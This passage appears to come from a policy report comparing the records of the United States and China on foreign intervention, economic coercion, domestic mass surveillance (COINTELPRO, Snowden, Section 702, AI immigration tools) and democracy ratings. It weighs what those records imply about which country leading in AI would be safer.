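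Levin counts an act only if a government meant it to help or hurt one side and gave up or risked something significant to do it, such as money or diplomatic relations. Secret party funding counts, but a friendly photograph or neutral election monitoring does not. The Soviet Union and Russia account for 36 cases. Together with the United States, they intervened in about one in nine competitive national elections. Nearly two thirds of the interventions were covert. Levin found only seven elections in which the two powers backed opposing sides, although officials have often defended interventions by saying that the other side was interfering too. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended the dataset to 2014 and rechecked the earlier years, which raised the number of cases for both powers by 37.4%.

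Kushi and Toft's total is the largest because their definition is the broadest. Toft told Tufts Now (2023) that the United States usually only displays force, for example by sending an aircraft carrier, and seldom goes to war with another state. The total also depends heavily on which cases the researchers count. *MIP Research*, an older page from the Military Intervention Project, reported more than 500 interventions, over a third of them after 1999. That would be more than 160, whereas Tufts Now gives 72 since 2000.

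### Guatemala as a single case

In 1954 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) helped overthrow Jacobo Arbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, whose land reform had taken property from an American fruit company. The CIA armed a small force of exiles and broadcast false reports of their advance until the army abandoned Arbenz. It was an early case of what Singh calls "making a fact".

O'Rourke records the American effort to overthrow Guatemala's government as one covert campaign from 1952 to 1954, although the United States encouraged three separate coups in that time. She classes the motive as hegemonic, meaning that the United States wanted to keep a country in its region subordinate. Military governments ruled Guatemala for most of the next three decades, and some 200,000 people died in a civil war that lasted until 1996. In her dataset, the campaign has the same weight as a 1979 plan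 against Grenada that the United States abandoned before carrying it out.

Adding up the three totals would be a mistake. The military dataset also includes covert operations, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022), so one event can appear in two datasets. The datasets also use different units. Levin counts eight American interventions in Italian elections, while O'Rourke, who groups successive elections together, counts two campaigns in Italy. Her count leaves out most support for friendly dictators who were already in power, and coups that Washington welcomed but did not help organize, such as Argentina's in 1976.

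O'Rourke compared the targeted countries with similar countries that the United States left alone. The targets appeared less likely to be democratic afterwards and more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing. This method cannot rule out that Washington picked countries already heading for trouble. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), Grauer notes that the risk of civil war and mass killing was greatest where the attempt to bring down the government had failed. AI that made covert action more reliable might therefore cause less of this violence, while bringing down more governments.

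### Whether a state without a rival fights more

No other state could match American power after the Soviet Union collapsed. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) argues that this made wars between the United States and weak states more likely. During the Cold War, a country threatened by one superpower could turn to the other, and both superpowers had reason to fear a wider war. Without a second superpower, a weak government that distrusts Washington has to protect itself, perhaps by building nuclear weapons, and Washington may attack to prevent that. Many other scholars expected American dominance to bring peace, because nobody would dare to challenge the United States and it could settle quarrels among other states.

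The great powers spent 18% of their years at war with other states from 1816 to 1945, when there were several of them, and 16% from 1946 to 1989, when there were two. The United States spent 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011 at war, or 59%.

These figures exaggerate the change. Eleven of the 13 years came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American troops were in Afghanistan. The Cold War figure also averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which rarely fought wars against other states. Korea and Vietnam seem to account for 13 of the 14 war years in that period, so the United States was at war for about 30% of it. Its share of years at war roughly doubled after 1989. Monteiro accepts that the period after 1989 is too short to test his theory properly.

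*Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) uses the military dataset, which provides many more cases. After allowing for the influence of earlier interventions on later ones, it finds that American interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990. Much of the increase may consist of minor incidents, since the dataset includes threats and displays of force. The paper also stresses that its finding is about the United States and not about conflict in the world as a whole. Great powers fought no wars against each other in the same decades, and such wars had killed tens of millions of people twice in the twentieth century.

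### The atomic monopoly

During its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949, the United States did not use its bombs to disarm the Soviet Union or to dictate terms to the rest of the world. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air for almost a year. He also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs.

The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, replies that the only nuclear attacks in history took place under the American monopoly. He thinks restraint took hold only once the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and that the same may be true of AI. Hiroshima and Nagasaki do show that an American president was willing to use a new weapon against cities when no enemy could retaliate in kind. But those attacks came in the last days of a world war, and the United States did not use the bomb again during the four years that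 its monopoly continued. It did not use the bomb in Korea either, although it had hundreds and the Soviet Union had only a few.

The nuclear monopoly was still a much smaller advantage than the one advocates of racing have in mind. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and Monteiro points out that the Soviet Union's superior conventional land forces offset them. Truman would have had to fight a long and terrible war to impose his will. His restraint is good evidence that the United States does not start such wars lightly, but weak evidence about what it would do if it could win quickly and with few losses. AI might make such a victory possible, if it could also defeat a nuclear deterrent.

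### Germany, Japan and the alliances

The occupations of Germany and Japan are a better test, because the United States had almost complete control there. The Soviet Union stripped eastern Germany of factories and installed a dictatorship. The United States fed the people in its zones, oversaw the return of democracy and included West Germany in the Marshall Plan, which gave western Europe about $13 billion. It ended the occupation of Japan in 1952 and, with Britain and France, that of West Germany in 1955. It held Okinawa until 1972 and kept military bases in both countries.

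The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that American leadership has been peaceful because it works through institutions that other states widely accept. American troops left France after its government told them to go in 1966, and they left the Philippines after its senate voted in 1991 to close the American bases there. By contrast, when Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded. Monteiro objects that Ikenberry's explanation depends on the character of American leadership, whereas his own theory would apply to any state without a rival.

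O'Rourke and Levin's data show that these alliances were less freely chosen than they looked. Covert American money helped pro-American parties in Italy, France and Japan win elections, so many voters chose the alliance without knowing who was paying for its supporters. The money probably did not secure the alliances by itself. Levin found that interference gains the favoured side about three percentage points on average, according to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024). That can settle a close election, but it cannot explain why the alliances have lasted more than 70 years.

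The United States also had a selfish reason to be generous, since it needed strong allies against the Soviet Union. It would no longer have that reason if its lead in AI were large enough to leave it without rivals.

### Health programmes and the cuts of 2025

In 2003 President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, a programme to treat and prevent HIV abroad. The State Department estimates that it has saved about 25 million lives, which is probably more than were lost in all the wars the United States has fought since 1945. The estimate comes from models, but saving even half that many people would be a great achievement. No Chinese aid programme has saved lives on a comparable scale.

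In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development and closed the agency. PEPFAR survived in reduced form. Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that year that cuts on this scale could lead to 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Other donors or a later Congress could still prevent many of those deaths, but the administration took less than six months to undo much of what four presidents had built. If American companies came to produce most of the world's wealth with AI, billions of people might depend on the same kind of generosity, and could lose it as quickly.

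### Venezuela, Greenland and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation, but not what it was used for. Maduro was a dictator who had almost certainly lost the 2024 election to the opposition, and many Venezuelans celebrated his capture. But Trump had no authorization from Congress or the United Nations. He said the United States would "run" the country and spoke openly about its oil. He then worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than with the opposition.

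The operation may not count as regime change under O'Rourke's definition, which requires a significant change to a country's ruling elite, administration or institutions. The raid removed only one man and his wife. It would clearly count as a use of force by Kushi and Toft's criteria. Later that month the Senate voted 51 to 50 to set aside a resolution that would have restricted further action in Venezuela.

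In the same month Trump demanded that Denmark, a NATO ally, give up Greenland, and threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing him. He dropped the threat on 21 January after meeting NATO's secretary general. The following month the Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs, which made such threats harder to carry out. On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

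Maduro and Khamenei had no nuclear weapons and no great power willing to fight for them, which is the position Monteiro considers most dangerous. Denmark could not have defended Greenland alone either, but it had the support of the European Union, a major economic power, and of many members of Congress. These are only three cases from one presidency, but they fit the theory that the United States uses force where it expects little resistance much better than they fit the older picture of a leader who respects his allies. No earlier president had threatened to take territory from a NATO member.

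### Chips, cloud services and sanctions

The United States can also pressure other countries without sending troops. Most international trade involves dollars at some point, so a foreign bank that loses access to American banks can hardly operate. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions with Sudan, Iran and Cuba that American sanctions prohibited.

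Control over AI chips works similarly. American companies design most of them, and American rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology. Since October 2022 the United States has used these rules to keep the best chips from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped advanced chip imports by most countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect.

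Cloud services give the US government more direct leverage, since providers can cut off access overnight. In 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.

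This kind of pressure has sometimes served good ends, as with the sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which most democracies supported. But pressure through AI could be much stronger. American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and a country whose hospitals, banks and ministries ran on American AI would find it hard to refuse Washington's demands. O'Rourke found that leaders the United States installed kept serving its interests only if they remained highly dependent on its aid. Washington might get the same obedience from a country that depended on American AI, without installing its leader.

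The threat is weaker when a country can buy from another supplier, or can download an open-weight model and keep running it during a dispute, although the country would still need chips.

### China's record since 1949

China has not fought a large war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew after about a month. Before that it sent troops into Tibet in 1950, fought the United States and its allies in Korea, and had border wars with India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969. It has settled its land borders with 12 of its 14 neighbours, often by giving up part of what it had claimed.

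China has been less accommodating at sea. It took the rest of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and built military bases on artificial islands in waters claimed by several countries. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected its main claims there, and it ignored the ruling. Its ships regularly ram Philippine boats or fire water cannon at them, and it threatens to take Taiwan by force.

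| Conduct | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent large ground invasion | Iraq, 2003 | Vietnam, 1979 |
| Covert action against governments | 64 attempts in 1947–89 | Arms for communist rebels in several Asian countries; no full count |
| Interference in elections | 81 cases in 1946–2000 | A Canadian inquiry confirmed attempts in Canada; no full count |
| Economic pressure | Sanctions, tariffs, limits on chips | Boycotts, limits on rare earths |

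A comparison of known cases is biased against the United States, because an open society leaves a longer record of its misdeeds. O'Rourke chose the United States for her study partly because declassified files, congressional inquiries and journalists have exposed so much of what it did in secret. Levin could include the Soviet Union because a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, spent 12 years copying secret files and smuggled his notes to the West. Levin left China out because no comparable source exists, so the empty counts in the Chinese column don't show that China did little.

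China's economic pressure is easier to see. It cut imports of Norwegian salmon after a dissident received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and imposed tariffs of up to 218% on Australian wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell many products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with the United States. The rule closely resembled the American one on chips, and China uses its control over things other countries need much as the United States does.

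### What the record can predict

The two records are hard to compare mainly because China has had far less power to misuse. For most of the period it was poor and had no navy that could operate far from home. In 1990 its economy was about 6% the size of the American one. It lacked the reach to kidnap a president in Caracas, so the absence of such acts from its record is weak evidence of good intentions.

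The case for racing depends on how an America with a commanding lead in AI would compare with a China that had one. With that lead, China would have the reach it has lacked. If Monteiro is right that any state without a rival is drawn into attacking weak ones, a dominant China would be too. The more one attributes American interventions to power itself, the less they count against an American lead in particular.

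To allow for this, we can compare how each country treats places it could already overpower. The United States has long been far stronger than any state in Central America and the Caribbean. According to Responsible Statecraft, Latin America and the Caribbean account for 34% of the interventions in the military dataset, more than any other region. Yet the United States has not attacked Canada, which is just as vulnerable, in more than a century, despite Trump's talk of making it the fifty-first state. Canada is a stable, wealthy democracy that has been friendly to American interests. This suggests that the United States tends to leave such countries alone, while poorer countries with governments it dislikes are much less safe.

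China's conduct is harsher where its control is most complete. It has governed Tibet and Xinjiang by force and ended Hong Kong's limited self-government in breach of an agreement with Britain. None of the three has had the chance to leave, unlike West Germany and Japan. But China regards all three as its own territory and has never controlled a distant country, so this record may not show how it would treat Brazil or Kenya.

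The American record is also an unreliable basis for extrapolation because it comes from a time when soldiers died in interventions, secrets leaked and voters lost patience. O'Rourke found that officials preferred covert action because it seemed to require little sacrifice, even though they knew it was more likely to fail. If robots replaced soldiers and AI replaced spies, intervention could require little sacrifice and be likely to succeed. If the 64 covert attempts of the Cold War had succeeded as often as the overt ones, about two times in three, about 42 rather than 25 would have put the American-backed side in power. The United States would probably have made more attempts as well.

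O'Rourke thinks security drove most of these interventions, which is a reason to expect fewer of them from a country with an overwhelming lead, since it would have less to fear. But 18 of the covert operations had a hegemonic motive, as in Guatemala, and the United States already had an overwhelming advantage over the countries it targeted in them. Monteiro's theory does not cover a state so strong that it controls how all others behave. Such a state might rarely have to fight, because other governments would give in first. The number of wars could then fall even as American coercion increased, and none of the three datasets would include cases where a government obeyed before anyone threatened it.

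On balance, the record gives reason to expect that a dominant United States would treat other countries better than a dominant China would, mainly because of what the United States did in Germany and Japan and because its allies have been able to refuse it. That expectation is much better supported for rich democracies than for the countries where the United States has usually intervened. It also rests on choices presidents made between 1945 and 2024, and the demand for Greenland shows that a president can make very different ones.

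## Documents and studies on American mass surveillance

US agencies have also spied on Americans, and burglars, leakers and official inquiries have made public many of the files that prove it. The agencies in these files needed human staff to read what they collected. AI could do most of that reading, which would let a government watch everyone instead of choosing whom to watch.

### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a series of secret campaigns to disrupt political groups inside the United States. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated it in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's report *COINTELPRO* (1976), based on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, counts 2,370 approved actions.

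The FBI had five official targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalists and the New Left, which the FBI could define only as "more or less an attitude". In practice, its targets were much broader. It labelled Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference a hate group, and its New Left targets included all of Antioch College.

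Agents sent anonymous letters accusing people's spouses of adultery, pressed employers to fire people, and had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics. They also spread false rumours that members of violent groups were police informers. An FBI section chief said he was sure that nobody had died as a result, and when asked whether that was luck or planning, he said it "just happened that way".

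The FBI turned to the secret methods of COINTELPRO partly because the Supreme Court had made it hard to prosecute communists. One former attorney general told the Church Committee that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another said he could not have stopped it. The committee also found that the FBI gave presidents political information they had not asked for, sometimes apparently to win their favour.

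This work was slow, averaging about three actions a week, and headquarters had to approve each one. An AI model could draft a week's worth of anonymous letters in seconds.

### The Snowden documents and the phone records

In June 2013 journalists began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The first was a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. Others described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained emails and other messages from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. Documents also showed that the agency had tapped links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

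The phone programme covered virtually all domestic calls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the NSA received the numbers, date, time and duration of each call, but not what people said. An analyst would start with a suspicious number, look up every number in contact with it, and then repeat the step up to twice. If every number has 75 contacts, the third step reaches about 420,000 numbers (75³).

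The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five members, then examined the programme with access to classified files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded that the programme "lacks a viable legal foundation", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying*. Two of its members thought the programme was legal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014).

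The board found no sign that the NSA had used the records against political opponents, which distinguishes the case from COINTELPRO. According to Common Dreams (2015), the government had still not ended the programme a year after the board's report. Congress ended it in June 2015. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

### How the FBI misused Section 702

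Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI can then search the collected messages for that American's name or email address, again without a warrant.

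The FBI is supposed to search only when it can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or, in limited cases, evidence of a crime. In April 2022 the special court that supervises the programme described more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports that the FBI searched for people connected with the 2020 George Floyd protests and the January 2021 Capitol attack, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. *Time to end the FBI’s FISA follies* (Eddington, 2023) adds that an FBI unit searched for people named in local homicide reports, including victims and their next of kin.

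The court still approved the FBI's procedures because, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023), the FBI had changed its systems and training since the summer of 2021, after all the violations in the opinion had taken place. The reported numbers support this reasoning. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to a government factsheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

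These counts may be too low. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, cites press reports that the court, in a later, unpublished ruling, criticized agencies for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Such searches would be missing from both the audits and the annual count.

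### Section 702 in 2026

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew it until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Democrats had turned against an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no career in intelligence, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

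The lapse has changed little so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay valid until they expire, and the court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". If a president could authorize the collection that way, Congress would lose much of the power it gains from making surveillance laws expire.

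In November Jay Clayton, who leads both the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force, signed a letter with the attorney general and the CIA director asking Congress to renew the law before Democrats take control in January. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees also want a quick renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden and others insist on a warrant for searches about Americans. Congress had not decided by 20 November.

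*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that even the warrant that reformers propose would protect only Americans, so agencies could still search freely for foreigners who use American email or cloud services. As the world comes to depend more on American AI, more of people's private lives will pass through companies that Section 702 or a successor law could reach.

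### Bought data and merged databases

The government can also buy what it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter v. United States that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records gathered from apps and advertisers, and agencies argue that the ruling does not cover purchases. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) quotes a lawyer who compares buying the data to a police officer paying your landlord to let him into your apartment. The NSA has confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

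Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance mattered partly because a promise to use AI only lawfully would still permit the analysis of purchased data.

Agencies also hold a lot of their own data, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how they share it. In March 2025 Trump ordered them to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with each other. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August received about 47,000. In November District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the tax authority had broken taxpayer confidentiality law, and blocked further transfers under that policy. In December another judge let ICE use addresses and other basic details from Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes.

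Each record reveals more when it is merged with others. A tax file shows where someone works, a health file shows when they visit a clinic, and a location record shows whom they meet. The courts have judged transfers of such records one at a time, and it is unclear whether any existing law would stop an AI system from combining the records that each agency may lawfully see.

### AI in immigration enforcement

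The American government has used such tools on people inside the country most extensively in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 ICE awarded the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. Agents also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot decline the scan, and the government keeps the photograph for 15 years even if the person is a citizen.

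Testimony at a trial in July 2025 showed that the number of human analysts still limited surveillance. Officials said analysts had checked more than 5,000 names for possible action against pro-Palestinian students and academics. Most of the names came from a private website that lists activists. The department moved analysts from other duties to handle the work, and they wrote between 100 and 200 reports. With AI, the same office could have written a report on every name. In September, District Judge William Young ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for what they had said.

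### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose the average American produces 10,000 tokens of text a day (the word fragments that language models process), or about 7,500 words, in messages, searches and transcribed calls. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read what 16 people produce in a day. Reading everything 340 million people produce would take about 21 million full-time readers, more than a tenth of all American workers. Even East Germany's secret police, with some 91,000 staff for 16 million people, had to choose whom to watch closely.

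A model would have to read about 1.24 quadrillion tokens a year (340 million × 10,000 × 365), which would cost about $1.24 billion at one dollar per million tokens. The table also uses two list prices for input text from late 2025. Its figures are illustrative and do not estimate the cost of any real programme.

| Price per million tokens | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model | $124 million |
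| $1 | Round figure | $1.24 billion |
| $5 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model | $6.2 billion |

A sensible agency would use the small model to screen everything and the better one to analyze only the most interesting 1%, for about $186 million. The main federal intelligence budget was about $76 billion in 2024, so the cost would hardly be an obstacle. This estimate excludes the cost of collecting and storing the text and of generating the model's answers. Encryption would also prevent the agency from reading some messages.

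Errors are a more serious limit on the stated purpose of such a system. If 3,400 of the 340 million people are planning an attack, and the model wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 3.4 million innocent people. At best one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter, and investigators would still have to work out which one. A government that wanted to find its critics would not have this problem, since critics are numerous and many do not hide. It could also tolerate mistakes. COINTELPRO harassed many people who belonged to none of the groups on its list, and this may have frightened others as much as harassing actual members did.

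### Whether surveillance changes what people read

Snowden's revelations let researchers measure how people react when they learn that a government may be watching. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013. Views immediately fell by 20% to 30%, depending on which articles he included, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

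In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and 40 of its main trading partners. They asked people to rate how much each term might embarrass a user or get them into trouble with the government. Searches fell most for terms that scored high on both. The declines were modest, but they included searches about health. They were larger in countries friendly to the United States than in those that American intelligence agencies would normally target.

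Both studies would be more convincing with data on individuals. The readers in Penney's study came from all over the world, and interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Marthews and Tucker compared many search terms and countries, so fading interest is less likely to explain the whole effect. If even a modest effect is real, it came from news reports about a programme that had never punished most of the people who read them. People who had seen a neighbour deported over an online post would probably react much more strongly.

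### Surveillance and repression in China

Researchers have been able to study surveillance in China, where the state uses it openly for political control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of almost three million Chinese government contracts with 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced protests, they used the weather, since people protest less when it rains. In places that had already bought more of the technology, fine weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. Companies that won these contracts went on to produce about 49% more software over the next two years, so repression also helped China's AI industry.

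In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that received digital surveillance systems at different times. Once the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot identify his opponents has to keep everybody reasonably content. If he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Drago and Laine expect the same danger from automation, but with surveillance there is evidence that it has already happened.

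The worst documented case of mass surveillance is in Xinjiang, and nothing in the American record since 1945 comes close to it. Leaked Chinese files published in 2019 describe a police platform that combined data from checkpoints, phones and informants. In one week of June 2017 it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

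The American and Chinese governments would both have access to cheap AI that can read communications, so the danger is largely common to both countries. Xu's mechanism is a greater danger in China, because American politicians still need votes from people who pose no threat to them. Section 702's reach into foreigners' data adds more to the danger from the United States. For Americans, AI may erase part of the difference between the countries, because a shortage of people to read their communications has protected them where the law did not.

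### How long exposure took

Defenders of an American lead can reply that the public learned of the American abuses and that Congress or the agencies then stopped most of them. The Chinese leaks brought no comparable reform. The table gives the timing for three American cases.

| Practice | Began | Public proof | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | Burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania | The FBI ended it within weeks; the Senate investigated from 1975 |
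| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | Snowden leaked documents | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| FBI searches on people in homicide reports | 2016 | 2023 | The government published a court opinion | The FBI tightened its rules from 2021, and Congress from 2024 |

The reply is right about the outcomes, and the third case is encouraging because official overseers found the problem and nobody had to break the law to reveal it. But exposure took six to 15 years. If AI becomes transformative within a few years, a delay that long could outlast the transition.

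Unconfirmed reports did not force a change either. *USA Today* described the phone programme in 2006, but the government did not confirm it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had collected their messages. Snowden's documents supplied much of the missing evidence four months later.

AI surveillance could also make the next exposure harder. Snowden was in touch with journalists for about six months before they published, and the burglars of 1971 planned their break-in for weeks. A government that could read everyone's messages would have a good chance of finding such people before they exposed anything.

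## Democracy ratings of the United States and China

Leaks lead to reform only if journalists can publish them and courts and legislators can act on them. Several organizations ask experts to rate how well these checks work in each country, and the ratings are the most direct numerical comparison of American and Chinese politics. They all show American democracy weakening in 2025, but by widely differing amounts.

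### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

The V-Dem Institute (short for Varieties of Democracy), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes the Liberal Democracy Index. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of free elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. Most of the data are answers from country experts, usually academics, to questions such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator independently.

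These experts often disagree. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) reports that the standard deviation of experts' answers to the same question is usually 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost a whole grade on a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem therefore combines the answers with a statistical model rather than a simple average. The model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, partly by comparing how experts rate the same countries or imaginary cases. If a strict expert gives a 2 where her colleagues give a 3, the model may treat the answers as agreeing. It produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty, which is wider where experts still disagree after this adjustment.

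V-Dem then combines the estimates into two scores. The electoral score, E, covers elections and the freedoms of expression and association. The liberal score, L, covers civil liberties and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive. The index is

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

Because the last term multiplies the two scores, good courts cannot fully make up for rigged elections. In 2025 the United States had an E of 0.74 and an L of 0.75. The formula gives 0.58 from these rounded figures, while the published score is 0.57. China had an E of 0.07 and an L of 0.14, which give 0.04.

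### The American fall in 2025

The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179. V-Dem found a larger one-year fall in only 36 of 25,464 annual country scores since 1789. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. V-Dem puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62 with 68% probability, and a range twice as wide would still exclude the 2024 score.

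*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that legislative constraints on the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61, their lowest level in over 100 years. The experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. Between 2023 and 2025, freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73, and civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82. Judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, which fits the court rulings against the president on the National Guard and on Anthropic.

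V-Dem's scores for election quality did not change, because it rates elections only in the years they are held and carried over its ratings of the 2024 elections. Even so, the formula implies that about half of the fall in the index came from a lower electoral score, which also includes freedom of expression.

V-Dem also reclassified the United States, a liberal democracy for more than 50 years, as an electoral democracy, which has free elections but weaker limits on its government. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators point out that the boundaries between these categories are arbitrary, so the new label adds little to the score. They also think Nord and colleagues overstate the decline of democracy worldwide. But they call the American fall "the big story" of the year, so that finding does not depend on the choices they criticize.

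### How much the gap with China narrowed

China ranked 171st in 2025 with a score of 0.04, about the same as in 2024. The gap between the two countries shrank by about a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.53, because the American score fell. The United States is still closer to Denmark, which leads the index with 0.88, than to China.

Two other organizations found a much smaller change. Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, scores them out of 10. The American figures in the table come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*. China's scores from Freedom House and the EIU are for 2024, and the last column assumes they stayed the same in 2025.

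| Index | US, 2015 | US, 2024 | US, 2025 | China | Narrowing of the gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | 9 | 4% |
| EIU (0–10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2.11 | 3% |

The indices also differ on when the decline happened. About two thirds of V-Dem's fall since 2015 came in 2025, compared with half of the EIU's and a third of Freedom House's. V-Dem's score recovered from 0.73 in 2020 to 0.79 in 2023, while the other two hardly moved or kept falling. Freedom House's figures show American democracy eroding slowly since about 2010, under presidents of both parties, whereas V-Dem's show it falling under Trump and partly recovering between his terms.

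Much of the disagreement comes from what each index counts. Freedom House grades 25 questions from 0 to 4, so a three-point fall can mean one grade lower on three questions. Few of the questions are about whether the legislature restrains the executive. The EIU gives equal weight to five categories, including political participation and political culture, and scores on both can hold steady when Congress stops investigating a president. V-Dem gives far more weight to checks on the executive. The symmetry objection is about those checks, so V-Dem is the most relevant of the three indices here, though not necessarily the most accurate.

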